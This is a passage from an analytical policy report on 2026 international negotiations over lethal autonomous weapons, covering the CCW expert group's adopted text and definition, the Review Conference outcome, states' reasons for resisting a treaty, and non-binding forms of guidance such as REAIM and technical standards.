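| Measures against automation bias | should | No reported deletion |
| Individual accountability | must | Measures on accountability kept |

The most contested loss was the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability", which were already missing from the December draft. They returned in 2026, and by July the draft required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the words' reinstatement on 2 September.

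Pakistan gave the clearest account of the purpose of the four concepts. A commander who has to judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and the weapon must behave that way consistently (reliability). Traceability and explainability matter after an attack. If the munition destroyed a bus, investigators would need a record of what its sensors detected and some explanation of why that matched an ammunition truck. Pakistan argued that without traceability and explainability, states could not establish individual accountability or investigate effectively. Earlier in the same meeting, Russia had objected that it was still unclear what the concepts meant and how states would apply them.

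The four words disappeared in stages. On 3 September, Chile noticed that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three. Switzerland called that day's draft the minimum basis for moving forward, and Norway described it as a "razor-thin landing zone". Neither country blocked the report that delegates finally adopted, although, according to Human Rights Watch, all four words had gone by then.

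The remaining requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, is weaker than the one in the December draft. That draft said states should ensure, through testing and training, that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". On 3 September the Chair changed this to "can be understood" because, he explained, an understanding is difficult to ensure. A good manual that the operator had never read might satisfy the new wording, but it would not have satisfied the old one.

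The text also covers less law than before. In the December text, human judgement and control were meant to support compliance with international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version refers only to IHL. The Chair's summary mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader, since human rights law still applies in war. The difference would matter most if police or border guards acquired such weapons. The ICRC points out that human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

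Deleting design and development may have the largest practical effect. Designers largely decide what appears on an operator's screen and whether the operator can abort an attack, long before a commander receives the weapon. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) find in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the adopted framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. Legal review fills part of this gap because, for parties to Additional Protocol I, it applies while a state is still studying or developing a weapon.

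Human Rights Watch does not list human review of individual targets among the deletions. The December draft did not require such review and contained only the broader assessment of legal obligations.

The central phrase also changed in September, when both the Chair and Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". In this order, "human" need not apply to "control", so a state could argue that a weapon's automatic limits are a form of control. That may read too much into the new order, because Human Rights Watch takes the adopted text to require human control as well as human judgement, and the Chair did not present the new order as a change of meaning.

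### The adopted definition

All these provisions apply only to weapons that meet the definition in paragraph 25 of the adopted report. Such a system combines at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by "a human being operating the system".

The 2024 draft definition covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. A weapon could therefore qualify even if a person identified the target and the machine only selected and engaged it. By December 2025 the draft had dropped "and/or", so a system had to perform all three functions to qualify.

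The other difference is how closely the parts must be connected. The 2024 draft referred to an "integrated combination". The campaign organisation Article 36 (2025) warned that this could imply a single physical unit, although the sensor and explosive might be on separate drones. The Chair later tried "functionally integrated", and the final report uses "operating together".

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari argues that this last change matters because functional integration restricted the definition to components that a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not part of the weapon under that wording. The phrase "operating together" does not require a component to be necessary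 for the weapon to work.

Sari's main concern is networked warfare. One sensor may detect a possible target, an analytical program may process the data, and any of several weapons may then strike. The next attack may use a different sensor and weapon. Which combination counts as the autonomous weapon system would then vary with the circumstances, and a state might be unable to determine it in advance. The Chair told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, because designers integrate components on purpose, whereas components can operate together in a much looser arrangement.

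The word "capable" could extend the definition further. Sari argues that under a literal reading, a sensor or program might count as part of a weapon system simply because it could help identify, select or engage a target. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon or means of warfare. He considers it unclear whether the Group intended this.

If Sari is right, the text could cover some of the decision-support software that the Geneva talks leave out. A program that ranks trucks for a human analyst would fall outside the definition as long as it had no link to an autonomous weapon. If the same program sent its rankings directly to such a weapon, it might count as one of the components "operating together". A state would then have good reason to include the program in its legal review, whatever its military called it.

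A narrower reading is possible, however. Grammatically, the whole combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and the components must actually be operating together. A sensor that could join a network one day but has not done so would not meet that requirement. The idea of capability was also not new, since the December draft already referred to components that "can identify, select, and engage". The looser link between components therefore seems the more important of Sari's two points.

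The Chair recorded before adoption that the definition does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the Group had considered and rejected proposals to make it do so. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he told delegates. On this view, a Patriot battery could qualify even in manual mode, because it can also fire without the operator. A state that uses its weapon only against empty vehicles cannot rely on the reference to loss of life to exclude it, because the Chair explained that "capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement.

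He also recorded how delegates should understand the phrase "specific group of targets" in one of the subparagraphs. It means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. Specifying only a class of targets and letting the weapon choose within it does not exclude the weapon from the definition. A munition that the commander sends after four trucks an analyst has spotted might therefore fall outside the definition, while one that searches for any ammunition truck on the road falls inside it. It is less clear how to classify a munition that can do both, because the exclusion depends on what people decided for one attack and the rest of the definition depends on what the machine can do.

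### How much the text adds to existing law

Much of the text repeats the rules of IHL. Türkiye understands the "must" paragraphs to reflect existing obligations, and the references to control and human judgement to set no legal standard beyond IHL. During the last week, the United States refused to support a new prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, arguing that existing prohibitions already cover such weapons.

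That prohibition is still one of the more useful provisions. The law of armed conflict already bans attacks whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The December draft applied this idea to weapons that choose their own targets, and added that people must also be able to anticipate the effects. The paragraph seems to have survived in some form, since Türkiye included its number in the list of "must" paragraphs. A military lawyer could use it to ask a supplier how a munition behaves when it encounters a kind of truck absent from its training data. The supplier would find the question harder to avoid if the words on predictability and reliability had stayed in.

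The limits on duration, area, target types and number of engagements come closest to adding to existing law. IHL requires feasible precautions, but no treaty on the conduct of attacks expressly requires a commander to set a time limit for an autonomous weapon. These measures turn the general duty into instructions an officer can write in an order. The ICRC likewise valued the list in the July draft as practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. But the measures were recommendations in December, and the paragraph containing them is not on Türkiye's list of "must" paragraphs, which Türkiye described as incomplete.

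The central requirement has more political than legal weight. States that disagreed for years about whether the law demands human control have now accepted, by consensus, that human judgement and control have a part in complying with it. A government would find it awkward to defend a weapon that nobody could control, but it could still decide for itself how much control is enough. Russia took this position the week after adoption, when it called human control important but said that states should choose its specific forms and methods.

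The text adds very little in law. It was drafted "without prejudging its nature", and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. Human Rights Watch regretted nearly every deletion but still considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Without waiting for a treaty, a defence ministry could copy the December measures into its own directive, replace "should" with "must" and fill in the missing numbers for each weapon it owns.

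## Why states have not agreed on binding rules

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, about ten weeks after their expert group adopted the elements text, to decide what to do with it. Most wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Early on Saturday 21 November, they settled for two more years of work on a document whose legal status they will decide later.

### The Seventh Review Conference

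Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move fastest, proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft binding protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had said in September that future work would need "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", and had named no end date.

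The two treaty plans differed by only five days of meetings. The expert group had met for 30 days over the previous three years, and the seven states wanted nearly that many days of formal negotiation in one year. That schedule would have given governments less time between sessions to consult their armed forces and given opponents less time to weaken the text.

*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority nevertheless backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

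Little of the proposal survived, according to Løvold. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, delegates were looking at a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain the term.

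During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer committed states to a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

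The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST, it will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could accept every paragraph and still refuse to make the result binding.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement". The new mandate is some progress on the Group's earlier ones. In 2021 the parties told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The new mandate returns to the verb "elaborate", but the Group must now produce a whole instrument. However, nothing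 happens if the Group fails to finish.

### The reasons states give

At a preparatory meeting in September, the week after the Group adopted its report, Russia said that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. It also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. It wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussions and thought that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia had earlier voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject because the draft pursued "an unacceptable goal for us", according to the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). At the November conference, Russia cited its 2024 working paper,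 which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

The United States viewed the September text more favourably. It praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement, but said the Group had run out of time on how the existing rules apply in detail and on when states should review modified weapons. It suggested expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states about their own practice. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the United States largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with IHL.

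The United States objects partly to international regulation itself, and better drafting of a rule on the human role would not resolve that objection. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States opposed a wider resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation said the resolution risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

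Israel gave few reasons. It said in September that the Group's report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome, and that Israel was ready to continue a "constructive discussion" in the CCW.

India was more forthcoming, calling the elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". But it warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and noted that states "inhabit different security realities". It wanted more time to deliberate and a forum for comparing how states apply the agreed elements, and it did not want a parallel set of rules elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts India with Israel, Russia and the United States among the powers that have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations.

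China's support for a treaty is conditional. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs backed negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states to agree first on a working definition and on the scope of regulation. The Group has since agreed on a definition, and China welcomed the Group's report in September, but China can still decide for itself when conditions are mature.

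The main European states differ mostly over speed and form. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. It wanted experts to examine unresolved details such as legal reviews of modified weapons. Germany called the September text "an excellent result" given the differences between states, and wanted further work on a "meaningful instrument". Italy said it had initially hoped for more but valued what the Group had agreed. On 22 October all three joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate.

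The United Kingdom did not join that call. In September it had stressed the need to preserve the consensus and draw on legal, military and technical expertise. Norway wanted negotiations to aim for a binding instrument but also to produce practical guidelines. Switzerland was open to combining legal and political commitments.

Ukraine did not speak in the September debate, but its military situation suggests a reason it may be cautious about strict limits. A drone that can complete an attack by itself is useful when jamming cuts the operator's link.

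The seven states behind the one-year plan gave different reasons for moving quickly. Austria feared that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine IHL, and Ireland pointed to the growing use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. Mexico argued that the law had to move as fast as the technology, and Brazil opposed another mandate that only allowed deliberation. Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussion and proposed cutting the meetings to five days if states insisted on more discussion. Belgium warned at the UN in October that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW.

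The ICRC, which attends as an observer, shared their impatience. Its delegate told the September meeting that the Group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

### What the counts of supporters measure

Several figures for support circulated in the autumn of 2026, and each answers a different question.

| Number of states | Date | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | 29 October | Voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for negotiations on "an instrument" |
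| 130 | Running total | Expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | Middle of the November conference | Supported, or were open to, negotiating a binding instrument |
| 76, including 70 CCW parties | 4 September | Supported negotiations based on the elements text |
| 50 | 22 October | Called for a strict negotiating mandate |
| About 12 | November conference | Supported a one-year deadline |

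The First Committee deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, whether or not it belongs to the CCW. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, gives the number of votes for the committee's October resolution. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states abstained. The resolution called only for "an instrument", so the 163 supporters may include states that prefer voluntary guidelines to a treaty. Support grew by seven votes from a year earlier, when the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots. The 164 votes of December 2025 were cast in the full Assembly.

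The figure of 98 states is closer to a count of treaty supporters. The Stop Killer Robots headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts them all as supporters, but JURIST describes them as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. A state that is open to negotiations may withdraw when it sees the terms.

The count of 76 comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring team. It adds 26 states in March 2026 and four in the last session to the 46 that had declared support by the end of 2025. These states accepted the text as a basis for negotiations, but some have not explicitly supported a binding instrument. The drafts they endorsed also predated the final week's deletions. Brazil, Cuba and Norway said afterwards that even the weakened version was enough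 to start negotiations from.

Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, says about a dozen states oppose binding rules (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). They are much more prominent in the discussions than that number suggests. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 countries that spoke most in March 2026, eight did not support a binding instrument, 13 did and five had not declared a position.

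### The consensus rule

The need for consensus is the most direct explanation for the November result. A majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and each concession that night was meant to win over Russia and the United States.

States have still reached agreements under this rule, including the September report and the earlier protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The rule therefore doesn't explain by itself why some states use their veto against a treaty on autonomous weapons.

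Human Rights Watch (2022) also blamed the CCW's lack of common purpose and deadlines, and threats to inclusivity. The new mandate sets an end date, but a state that doesn't want a treaty has little reason to worry if the talks miss it.

### Military advantage, distrust and current wars

The evidence that states oppose a treaty in order to keep a military advantage is indirect. No delegation in the September debate gave this as its reason, though India's reference to security realities and Russia's reference to defence interests came closest.

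For example, suppose two armies have the munition that hunts ammunition trucks, and one accepts a legal limit of forty minutes per flight. If the other lets its munitions circle for four hours, the first army needs six launches to cover the road for as long as one of the other's. Both armies might prefer that neither keep such weapons circling near towns, but each would have to trust the other to comply.

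Military power alone does not predict a state's position. France, Germany and Italy, which have advanced arms industries, joined the October call for a strict mandate, but the United Kingdom did not. Some rules on the human role also do not put an army at a disadvantage. Armies have their own reasons to train operators to catch a machine's mistakes, since the Patriot accidents in 2003 killed allied airmen. Distrust between states is a stronger objection to limits on range, duration or speed than to training requirements.

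Because of current wars, states would give up more by accepting those limits. Deen links the demand for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran. Many drones still have a human pilot who chooses the target, so that list may overstate how much autonomy is in use. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Ireland sees battlefield use as a reason to agree on rules quickly. A government whose soldiers depend on such weapons may draw the opposite conclusion. By contrast, states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies relied on them.

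But the deadlock predates the wars now being fought with these weapons. Human Rights Watch found the same obstacles at the CCW's previous Review Conference in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The fighting has probably hardened some positions since then.

### Existing law, definitions and "control"

Russia refused to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, even though the November draft came close to only restating existing law. The draft suggested that the new instrument would primarily "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". If existing law already covers autonomous weapons completely, Russia should have very little to lose from such a protocol.

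Lawyers reasonably worry that readers may assume anything missing from a written list of rules is lawful. Russia's insistence that states choose their own methods of control suggests a simpler reason for its resistance, which is that a written rule would commit it to one reading of duties that are now vague.

The disagreement with the United States is narrower. American delegates want more detail on how existing rules apply and on the "specific measures" states should take, but they favour a voluntary text. Supporters of a treaty reply that states did not write the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. They have a good case, but the elements text, like existing law, leaves open how much time and information a person needs. Turning it into a protocol would give it legal force without filling that gap.

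Definitions are a much smaller obstacle than they were. For years, states could argue that they didn't know what they would be regulating, and the United States acknowledged in September that a definition had "long eluded" the Group. Some doubts remain about networks of sensors and weapons, and the ICRC still wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. These are disputes about the content of a treaty, and states could settle them while negotiating it.

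Some states have also become more willing to accept the word "control". Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier round of talks in which Russia and the United States objected to references to human control as a critical issue. By September 2026, both were linking human control to compliance with IHL.

They still disagree with treaty supporters about how much control is enough and who decides. Norway told the preparatory meeting that finding "the limits of acceptable autonomy" still lay ahead. The ICRC regretted that the report restated general principles without giving developers and users the operational guidance they need. States could agree on the word partly because they had left these questions open.

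### Verification and secrecy

Compliance with a rule on human judgement is harder to verify than a limit on missile numbers, because inspectors can't observe a decision that an officer made last month. A strike with the truck-hunting munition would look the same from outside whether the commander had considered it for eight seconds or an hour. A log could record what was on the screen, who approved the launch and how long that person took, but the army that launched the weapon would hold the log and might have reasons to withhold or alter it. Examining the weapon may not help much either, because some systems, such as the Patriot, let the crew switch between manual and automatic firing.

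The difficulty of verifying compliance is a weaker argument against a treaty than it first appears. The proportionality rule also depends on what a commander expected before an attack, yet states made it binding. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system. In the September debate, none of the United States, Russia, India or Israel gave verification as a reason for caution. Some measures are easier to check than others. For example, an engineer with access to a munition could test whether it shuts down after forty minutes.

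Armies have good reasons to keep some of these details secret. An enemy who knew about the forty-minute limit could hide the trucks under a bridge until the time ran out. But secrecy can also protect an army from embarrassment or prosecution. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies, as with Lavender's unpublished review times or the Pentagon's unreleased review of the Minab strike.

Because of secrecy, checking compliance with a rule is harder than agreeing on one. But a state can describe its approval procedure without revealing a weapon's settings. The United States has proposed voluntary exchanges, and India has similarly asked for a place to compare practice, which suggests that both governments think they could share something useful.

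### What majority voting or guidance could get round

The CCW may already give states a way to avoid the veto through a majority vote. Article 8 of the Convention allows a majority of the parties, at least 65 states according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), to call a conference on a new protocol. Panama suggested exploring this option in September. The 70 parties that support negotiations on the elements text would be enough to call one, although some of them might not want a conference that the United States and Russia opposed. Article 8 also provides for the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus, so opponents could try to restore the veto when the conference adopts the protocol.

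Voting could settle the remaining arguments over definitions and what control requires, at least for the states that joined. The majority would first have to resolve its own differences, including whether to ban weapons that target people and whether to mix binding rules with guidelines.

Adopting a treaty by vote would not end the distrust, because a vote can't make Russia or the United States join. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the states most able to develop and use these weapons. Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW presents the same problem. A treaty would still bind its members, but it would not assure them about an enemy outside it or, by itself, open anyone's logs to inspection.

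Guidance on the human role can avoid more of these obstacles. A defence ministry can issue a directive to its own forces without Russia's consent. It also doesn't have to decide whether IHL already requires human control, since it can limit a flight to forty minutes under either view. The directive can name a particular weapon instead of defining a category, and can cover the decision-support software that the Geneva talks leave out. The ministry can publish the procedure, keep the sensitive numbers classified and have its own inspectors read the logs.

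Guidance doesn't remove distrust either. An army that restricts itself still doesn't know what its enemy will do, and its commanders may abandon the restriction when they start losing. Voluntary guidance is therefore most likely to last where an army would benefit from following it even if its enemy did not, for example by checking for a recent image before a strike or testing how often operators catch errors. A binding promise from the other side matters more for limits that reduce an army's range or speed.

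## Choosing the form of guidance

A defence ministry can write its forty-minute limit on flights into a directive, an order for one operation or a purchase contract. If it also wants other armies to accept limits, it can seek a joint promise from governments or support the writing of a manual or a technical standard. Companies can also set conditions for the armed forces that use their software.

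Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, name three conditions that help a norm spread between states: important states can accept it, others can check compliance, and someone can enforce it. Forms of guidance short of a treaty rarely meet all three. Governments can accept a general promise quickly, but nobody can easily check whether they keep it. A commander can check and enforce an order, but only among their own troops.

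| Form | Who writes it | Whom it reaches | How detailed it can be | Typical time | What happens on breach | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Diplomats, led by a host or sponsor | States that endorse it | Mostly principles | Months to two years | Criticism | Major powers stay out, or states sign and change nothing |
| Expert manual | Legal and military specialists, with or without governments | Mainly legal advisers | Very detailed on law | Three to four years | Nothing directly | States ignore it or reject the parts they dislike |
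| Technical standard | Volunteers in a standards body, many from industry | Developers and buyers who adopt it | Measurable design and test requirements | Often about five years | Loss of certification or a contract, if a buyer insists on the standard | No buyer insists on it |
| National directive | Defence ministry | Its own staff and forces, and suppliers indirectly | Named approvers, reviews and tests | Months to years | Refusal of approval, or discipline | Vague terms, waivers, a change of government |
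| Rules of engagement | Commanders and military lawyers | Forces in one operation | Exact limits on place, time and targets | Days to months | Discipline or prosecution | Commanders loosen them under pressure, out of public view |
| Purchase requirement | Ministry's buyers and engineers | One supplier | Exact features and tests | Length of the purchase | Withheld payment or cancellation | The buyer accepts less, or operators misuse a good product |
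| Supplier's conditions of use | Company | Its customers | Bans on particular uses | Weeks to months | Loss of the service | The customer goes elsewhere or retaliates |

### Political commitments

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. Each of the three summits produced a non-binding document that covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

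At The Hague, REAIM (2023) issued a Call to Action whose supporters promised to work to keep people responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They also backed human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". They thus acknowledged the problem of an officer who has only seconds for each target, but proposed little to deal with it beyond research, education and training.

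REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Seoul text known as the Blueprint for Action, is closer to the language of the Geneva talks. It provides for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. Under the Blueprint, personnel should also be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what the software produces. States later deleted explainability and traceability from the Geneva text. Trust is an odd item on the list, since officers review proposed targets partly to catch the software's mistakes.

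The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on a background page for the third summit that the Blueprint contains principles to ensure "meaningful human control". That phrase isn't in the Blueprint, and the United States, which endorsed the document, has long preferred other wording. A drafter who relied on the ministry's summary could easily overstate what governments had accepted.

The third document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, comes from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 and is the most practical of the three. It recommends that decision-support systems support human judgement and not replace it, with the right degree of human involvement depending on factors including training and fatigue. Operators should have a structured period of training and familiarisation before they use a system in operations. Forces should keep audit trails and set up ways to report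 incidents.

For the depot at the edge of town, this would mean that officers had practised with the software before using it, and that investigators could later find out what it had recommended. Each force would still decide how much practice was enough and how tired an officer could be when using it.

Support for REAIM fell at the third summit. In The Hague, more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action by the closing session (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). Two days after the Seoul summit, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that 61 states supported the Blueprint (*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed on the last day (Pandey, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, 2026).

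More states signed later. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 three weeks afterwards, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The fairest comparison is between 61 and 35, because both figures date from around the end of a summit. It is less clear whether support grew between the first two meetings, because RSIS gives only "more than 50" for The Hague.

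RSIS, a research school in Singapore, partly blames the loss of momentum after the summit was postponed from 2025. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports delegates' view that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate. The declaration had also become more specific, which may have discouraged some countries from signing.

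Which states are missing matters more than how many endorsed. RSIS notes that China and the United States both endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. India, Israel and Russia are also missing from the Spanish list, though Britain, France, Türkiye and Ukraine are on it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that middle powers should still continue and use REAIM to help each other build expertise. When RSIS wrote, nobody had announced a fourth summit.

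A long list of signatures can also be misleading. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which a state adopts a norm for its reputation but does not change its behaviour. Forty-five governments that meant to introduce audit trails would achieve more than 61 that had only agreed on principles. REAIM has no procedure for checking which signatories have acted on what they signed.

The United States launched a separate text at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain each of the Declaration's ten measures in a commentary with the same title. Shawn Steene helped to develop the Declaration at the Pentagon, so the commentary is a good guide to its intended meaning but a poor source of criticism.

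Under the Declaration, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand a system well enough to make "context-informed judgments" about it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences, and forces should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures apply to all military AI, including payroll software. Endorsing states also promised to publish appropriate information about how they were carrying out the measures, but the Declaration provides for audits only by a state's own defence personnel.

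Support grew quickly at first. Steene and Jenks give 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reports 47 by 22 November. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 for the following March, when the endorsing states met and planned three working groups. According to Just Security, the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The US was the sponsor, and because there was no treaty to withdraw from, the process could end once the new government no longer convened the meetings.

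The United States had also softened the text before most states endorsed it. The February 2023 version, covered by Inside Unmanned Systems in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, included "appropriate levels of human judgment" and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither was in the November version, which refers only to "appropriate care".

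Almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons reappeared in the Seoul Blueprint but is missing again from the A Coruña text. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States accepted the sentence in Seoul.

### Expert manuals

The Montreux Document of 2008 covers private military and security companies, which many governments had begun to hire in Iraq and Afghanistan with little understanding of how the law applied to them. Switzerland and the ICRC held meetings of government experts between January 2006 and September 2008, and consulted the industry and civil society. Seventeen states approved the document, including the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan.

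The document has two parts. The first restates existing legal obligations, grouped by whether they apply to the state that hires a company, the state where the company works or the state where it is based. The second contains more than 70 good practices, such as checking the background of guards and writing training requirements into contracts. Governments could accept the second part because the document states that it creates no new obligations. The document also takes no position on whether states should use such companies, a question that could have divided the participants for years.

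Nearly 60 states now support the document, but much of its practical effect came from buyers of security services. The industry adopted an international code of conduct in 2010, and companies, governments and civil society groups later set up an association to oversee it. A management standard for security companies followed in 2012. The US defence department required its security contractors to comply with the standard, and the State Department required companies that guard its diplomats to belong to the association. A guard company could therefore lose business by ignoring advice that had no legal force. None of this restrained Russia's Wagner group, whose main customer had not joined and did not ask for compliance.

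Independent experts wrote the *Tallinn Manual*. In 2009 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, invited about 20 of them to work out how the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations. The ICRC and US Cyber Command sent observers. The experts published 95 rules in 2013, each with a commentary. They had to agree unanimously on the wording of a rule, but the commentary records where they disagreed about its meaning.

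Critics complained that the first group was too Western. The organisers added experts from countries such as China and Thailand for the second edition, which appeared in 2017. It has 154 rules and also covers peacetime. The Dutch government arranged meetings where more than 50 states could comment on the drafts. The experts still decided the text, and no government had to approve it.

Military lawyers use the manual widely as a reference, but states have been more reserved. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), by Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, examined 11 cyber operations and found that governments rarely relied on the manual's rules in public, even when they were the victims. Many preferred to keep their legal options open.

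The manual's influence shows more clearly in the legal positions that governments later published. One of its rules prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's attorney general denied that current law contains such a rule, and a year later France and the Netherlands said that it does. The experts had stated the rule precisely enough for governments to accept or reject it, though they had not settled whether it was law.

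A manual on AI in targeting could state the rule that forces must take "feasible" precautions, then record whether experts think a force may cite a lack of time if it bought software that works too fast for its staff to keep up. Diplomats who work by consensus would probably leave that case out.

The choice between the two models depends on what the sponsors need. Government experts know how their own forces work and can commit their ministries to a text, but they will avoid questions that embarrass them. Independent experts can answer those questions, but they may know little about classified systems, and a government can dismiss their answer as a private opinion. Either process takes three or four years, which is a long time in military AI, so a manual should cover legal duties and staff procedures that will outlast the current software.

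### Technical standards

Standards are the most detailed way to guide engineers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes many of the standards behind everyday electronics, including Wi-Fi. In 2024 a volunteer research group in its standards arm published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, which covers autonomous and AI systems for military use. The framework sets out the decisions people have to make over a system's life, from the first idea to retirement.

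The Geneva text no longer refers to design and development. The framework helps with this weakness by showing project managers where design choices arise and who ought to be involved. But it is guidance, not a standard, so a laboratory cannot certify that a weapon complies with it.

A full IEEE standard takes longer. Members first approve a project, then a working group writes a draft and a wider group votes on it. At least 75% of that group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the votes cast for or against must be in favour. IEEE 7000, a standard for considering ethical concerns in system design, took from 2016 to 2021.

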